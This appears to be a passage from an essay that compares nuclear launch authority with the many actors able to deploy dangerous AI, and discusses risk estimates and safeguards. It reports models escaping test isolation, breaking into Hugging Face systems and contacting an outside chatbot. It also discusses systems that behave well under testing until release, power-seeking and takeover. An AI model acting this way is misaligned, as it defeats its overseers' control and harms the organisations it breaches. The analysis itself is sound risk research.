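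In the chapter he estimates the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year, give or take a factor of three. He thinks 10% is too high, because the world has survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it implies that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before war became likely. That period would include about 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis, and he doubts that the world would survive them all.

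Hellman's estimate depends heavily on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, and McGeorge Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.8%, and Bundy's imply 0.015%. Bundy did not know at the time about the tactical weapons in Cuba or the nuclear torpedoes, which is a reason to give his figure less weight. But some of Hellman's inputs may be too high. He suggests a chance of about 25% that B-59 would have used its torpedo, partly because Savitsky, one of the two officers in the story, wanted to use it. Two people are a small sample, and Savitsky would have needed help from others on board.

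Barrett and colleagues studied a narrower danger, that American or Russian leaders might launch because they mistook a false alarm for an attack. They combined the rate of false alarms with the chance that an alarm reaches the leaders and the chance that the leaders then launch. American warning systems produced between 43 and 255 minor alarms a year from 1977 to 1983, and either zero or two serious ones. The chance that leaders would launch is the weakest input, because Barrett and colleagues knew of only one occasion when a leader had explicitly considered it, after Norway launched a research rocket in 1995. They began by treating every probability of launch as equally likely. After one case in which the leader did not launch, that method gives an average probability of one in three that a leader would launch the next time. They acknowledge that the method probably overstates some risks,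 but they also left out many ways a war could start.

The table compares these results with two broader sources. Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters. The figures from Williams and colleagues are forecasts for 2045 converted into yearly rates.

| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Major nuclear war | About 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | Median 0.9%, mean 2% |
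| Barrett and colleagues, crises only | The same | Median 0.3%, mean 1% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | About 0.05% |

The chance of 80 years without a nuclear war is 45% if the yearly risk is 1%, as Hellman estimated, and 96% if it is 0.05%, the lowest estimate. That roughly twofold difference is too small to show from the historical record which estimate is closest.

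These estimates also give little guidance on the risk from any one crew or commander. Barrett and colleagues excluded unauthorised launches, and none of the other figures in the table separates unauthorised launches from decisions by national leaders. If unauthorised launches made up nearly all of Hellman's 1% and 1,000 groups could launch, each group's average chance of starting a nuclear war would be one in 100,000 per year. If they made up a tenth of it, which seems more plausible given how much of the danger comes from leaders, the chance would be one in a million.

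## Whether the nuclear count bears on many-actor estimates for AI

Some arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) use the same arithmetic as the nuclear count. If each company, government or individual able to deploy a dangerous AI system has some chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does grows with their number. The nuclear record seems to be evidence against these arguments, since hundreds or thousands of people could have used a nuclear weapon in the past eighty years and none did.

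### More developers, more chances of failure

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion, and that can make and carry out plans. Carlsmith worries that some of these systems will seek power in ways their developers did not intend. He put the chance that they permanently disempower humanity by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

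Carlsmith expects that once some developers can build such systems, more and more will gain the ability unless someone actively prevents it. These developers will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives, and "even if many actors are adequately cautious and responsible, some plausibly won't be". Some will be overconfident about their own systems. Others will accept more risk, care more about profit, or work where no regulator or court can hold them to account. Careless developers may also pull ahead, because safety work takes effort away from making systems more capable. But he notes that responsible developers often have more money and talent.

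Carlsmith cautions that developers' failures may be correlated. If safe systems turn out to be easy to build, they will be easy for nearly everyone, and the number of developers will hardly matter. He also points out that similar reasoning applies to many industries. Drug companies compete fiercely and gain a lot from being first, yet regulation, legal liability and market forces seem to have kept their safety standards up. He regards it as an empirical question whether AI will go the same way.

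The first caveat can change the result a great deal. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of deploying a system that fails badly. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 46% with 12 developers and 99% with 100. Now suppose instead that there is an even chance that the methods everyone uses are sound, so that nobody fails, and an even chance that they are flawed, so that each developer has a 10% chance of failing. Each developer's overall risk is still 5%, but the chance of at least one failure is 36% with 12 developers and 50% with 100, and adding more developers cannot raise it above 50%.

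Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, described a more extreme possibility, in which a very large number of people could build an unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone could build a safe one. AGI means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Large organisations made most of the progress, but smaller teams were close behind and could reproduce impressive results with far fewer resources. She doubted that the leaders could keep their software secret from a determined thief. Researchers also expected openness, so a secretive organisation would have trouble recruiting. In a variant of her scenario, somebody builds a safe system first, but it cannot protect the world from the unsafe ones that soon follow.

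Bergal offered this as an intuition and asked readers whether to take it seriously. She thought other writers paid more attention to races among a few developers, which are still a common concern. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a University of Pennsylvania essay collection, Miles Brundage warns that competition is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents, misuse or war. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the danger comes largely from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that faster development could make the world more stable. Neither argument needs a large number of developers, since two would be enough for a race.

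### If hundreds were able to fire and none did

The nuclear record is good evidence that a catastrophe isn't inevitable just because many people are able to cause one. In 1962 at least 400 groups were probably able to use a nuclear weapon without a code from above, and in 1975 at least 120 were. They belonged to several countries and went through several crises, yet no nuclear explosion resulted. A large number of actors makes catastrophe nearly certain only if each one's chance of causing it is high enough, so an argument about AI has to account for that chance too.

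Carlsmith claims only that more developers mean more risk. The nuclear record does not contradict him, because eighty years without a nuclear war is compatible with a total risk of more than 3% a year. Bergal made a stronger claim, that AGI was "much more likely to go existentially badly" if more than a few well-resourced developers could build it. She too was comparing levels of risk, and did not call disaster inevitable.

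If 1,000 groups could have fired nuclear weapons over 40 years, the upper limit on each group's chance of doing so was about one in 13,000 a year. If AI companies and users were exactly as restrained as those groups, twelve companies at that limit would have a combined risk of about 0.1% a year, while 10,000 independent users of a dangerous model would have a combined risk of 53% a year. The true nuclear rate was probably well below the limit, so the 53% figure is not a forecast. But even if the comparison were perfect, the nuclear record would be reassuring only about a small number of actors, such as a dozen companies, and would barely constrain estimates of the risk from a much larger number of users.

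### Commanders and developers compared

The comparison is far from perfect, mainly because the two groups face different choices. Firing a nuclear weapon was an extraordinary act, and nearly everyone who could do it wanted to avoid it. AI companies exist to deploy AI systems, and the leading ones do so several times a year. The risk from a company therefore depends mostly on whether it can tell a dangerous system from a safe one, and on whether people can contain the damage if it gets this wrong. Decades in which officers chose not to fire are evidence about restraint, but they provide little evidence about either of those abilities.

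The Pentagon also screened the officers, trained them for years, made most of them work in pairs and removed between 3 and 5% of them each year. AI companies choose and supervise their staff too, though mainly for other qualities, so the nuclear record has some bearing on whether an employee would deliberately cause a disaster. It has almost no bearing on what people outside the companies would do, because nobody has screened them.

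Military discipline also weakens the evidence. A thousand crews learned the same rules from the same few armed forces, so their record is closer to a handful of long tests of human restraint, one for each military organisation, than to a thousand independent tests. Most of those organisations succeeded in teaching people not to fire without orders. Twelve AI companies in several countries, with different owners and rules, might vary more than a thousand Minuteman officers did.

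Predelegated authority provides even less evidence than the number of years suggests. As far as anyone knows, the emergencies it covered never arose, so commanders hardly ever had to decide whether to use it. An AI company has to decide whether to release a model every time it finishes one. If 12 companies each released three major models a year, they would make 36 release decisions annually. With a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic mistake each time, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years would be about 30%.

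The incentives also differ. An officer who fired on an ordinary day had nothing to gain and would probably have lost his family and his country. Carlsmith lists several attractions of deploying an AI system, including profit, power, prestige, curing diseases and getting there before a rival. He imagines scientists who have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and win elections, but might seize power given the chance. He thinks somebody would use them anyway, and those who refused would fall behind.

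Developers also have strong reasons to be careful. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and notes that people who release something deadly enough put themselves and their families at risk. But these incentives work best against dangers that developers can see. A system that often misbehaves is hard to sell, but until it fails, one that behaves well in every test and fails only in rare circumstances can be very profitable.

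An officer who fired a nuclear missile would have known what he was doing, even if he was wrong about the reason, but a developer may not know that a deployment is harmful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model built for long-running tasks, and they saw kinds of failure that none of its existing tests had captured. OpenAI suspended access, designed new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. Limiting use to a few people worked as a precaution in this case. Carlsmith fears a worse one, in which a capable system that understands it is being tested could behave well until after its release. The unilateralist's curse also applies to decisions to deploy AI, and errors of judgement about them are likely to be much larger than those about starting a nuclear war.

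Accidents with nuclear weapons may be a better comparison than unauthorised launches, because a developer who releases a dangerous system by mistake has not decided to do harm. None of the many accidents with American weapons produced a nuclear explosion, which is some evidence that good engineering can make up for human error. Carlsmith, however, calls the human record of safety at nuclear plants, weapons facilities and high-security biology laboratories "very far from comforting". He also points out that an AI system that seeks power might resist containment, unlike nuclear contamination, which does not try to spread.

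### Who could deploy a dangerous system

Counting each AI company as one actor, as people often do when discussing AI risk, may understate the number of AI actors in the same way that counting nine states understates the number of nuclear actors. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety policies that twelve companies had published since an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Twelve is a reasonable rough count of the companies that matter most, though some are well behind the leaders and other developers have published nothing.

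Inside an AI company, the closest equivalent to launch authority is the right to approve a release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Like the officials who join an American president's emergency conference, the advisers can argue but have no veto.

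More people have access to a model than can approve its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on it, explains that staff use a new model in their everyday work before its public release. At that stage the model can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in the level of danger. An employee who wanted to misuse the model would have some of the advantages of a crew with custody of an unlocked weapon, although OpenAI monitors all such use.

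A model may also act without anyone's permission, which no nuclear weapon could do. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, so a count of the people who could approve a deployment would have missed this case. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during tests. Similar failures at three companies suggest that the companies' risks are correlated.

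The largest group is people who can download a model. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run it on suitable computers without the developer's knowledge. Some companies publish the weights of their best models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since the best publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

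Other measurements give a similar or somewhat longer delay. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten on tests with private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to real ability, because developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or not. These figures also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the delay behind the leading companies' internal models could be longer.

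| Possible AI actors | Number | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Main restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with published safety frameworks | 12 | Nuclear-armed states | Law, liability and reputation |
| People who can approve a release | Probably a few at each company | Leaders with launch authority | Advisers and board oversight |
| Staff who use unreleased models | Unknown, plausibly thousands | Crews with custody of weapons | Monitoring |
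| Thieves able to copy the weights | Unknown | A group able to seize a weapon | The company's security |
| People who download open weights | No fixed limit | None | Computing costs, and any abilities the developer removed |

The bottom row matters most for the pessimistic reading. Four years passed between the first American nuclear test and the first Soviet one, and only ten states have built nuclear weapons in eighty years. If a company trained a model with some dangerous ability tomorrow and others kept to their recent pace, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model within a year. A safeguard that depends on having only a few careful developers would then no longer work.

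Downloading a model does not by itself enable someone to cause a catastrophe with it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, although people can rent the machines they need. Bergal's small teams have also not kept up by themselves. Large, well-funded companies publish the best open weights, and most people only use them. If those few companies stopped publishing, most of the people in the bottom row would fall further behind the leaders every month.

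The delay also gives defenders time. The leading companies and their customers have been able to do whatever an outsider can do with an open model for months, using better models. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI can help people find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Nobody in the Cold War could have used a few months' head start to make cities safe from nuclear attack. If defence works, a large number of AI actors is much less dangerous than the same number of people with nuclear weapons. Otherwise, the world is in Bergal's second scenario, where having a safe system first is not enough.

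### One project or several

If more developers mean more risk, one remedy is to have fewer. Some people have proposed merging the main Western efforts into a single government-backed project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, compares this with keeping several separate projects. A single project would end racing between Western companies, but the United States might use the combined computing power to go faster, and China might speed up in response. The paper also points out that merging would end any "races to the top", in which companies compete to look safer than one another.

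The effect on security is unclear too. If a thief has an independent 20% chance of success against each of three projects, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 49%. One project with equally good security would cut that to 20%. But it would hold everything worth stealing, so it might attract larger and earlier attacks. Forethought adds that a merger would leave fewer systems to protect but not necessarily fewer components.

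Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a single AI project would be better than several. It tentatively guesses that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate too much power. Sole presidential authority over nuclear weapons has the same drawback.

Nuclear history also suggests that a merger would reduce the number of actors by less than its supporters might hope. In 1962 the United States had one nuclear arsenal under a single chain of command, but hundreds of crews were able to use a weapon. A single AGI project would similarly have thousands of staff, many copies of its model and probably military users. The number of people who could misuse the model would depend on the project's internal controls, and several separate companies could adopt the same controls.

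### Nuclear safeguards and their AI counterparts

Release reviews are the closest AI equivalent of the rule that no one may carry out a critical launch step alone. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method based on trial and reward. OpenAI calls fully rigorous documentation an aspiration. The group that advises on these decisions and the leaders who make them belong to the same company and face the same commercial pressure, much as every officer who could block a submarine launch lived aboard the same submarine. But a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's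 board oversees the decisions, and outside testers examine the most capable models before public release.

OpenAI can also recall a model that is still on the company's computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company had been much slower in September 2026, when a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A faster switch shortens only the part of such a delay that comes after someone has decided to stop the job.

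If Control Room itself breaks down, the models stop. A nuclear force could not adopt that rule, because an enemy could disarm it by cutting its communications. The demand that weapons must always work applies much more weakly to AI companies, because an unnecessary halt loses them time and money but does not leave a country defenceless. They can therefore favour "never" far more than Strategic Air Command could. Competition still puts pressure on them to keep going. According to eWeek, OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs during development. A less careful rival could use that computing to build a better model.

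AI has only a partial counterpart to coded locks. While a model stays on its developer's servers, the company can refuse dangerous requests, cut off users and reserve some abilities for people it has vetted. OpenAI vets users of its strongest tools for cyber defence and the life sciences, though much less strictly than the Pentagon screens personnel. None of these controls restricts someone who has the model's weights. Kennedy's science adviser thought in 1962 that no available lock could fully protect a weapon from someone who had it and had time to work on it, and everyone who downloads a model is in that position.

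Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. This is more like removing a bomb's core than locking the bomb, since no unlock code restores the ability. But users can train a downloaded model further, and some may be able to restore the ability that way.

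Physical withdrawal did the most to reduce the nuclear count. From 1991 the United States, the Soviet Union and then Russia took thousands of tactical weapons away from the units that held them, with each side relying on the other to follow. AI companies could copy this mutual restraint, and OpenAI has called for laboratories to act together, with government help, to keep development from getting ahead of safety. They could not copy the withdrawal, because taking a model off a company's website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.
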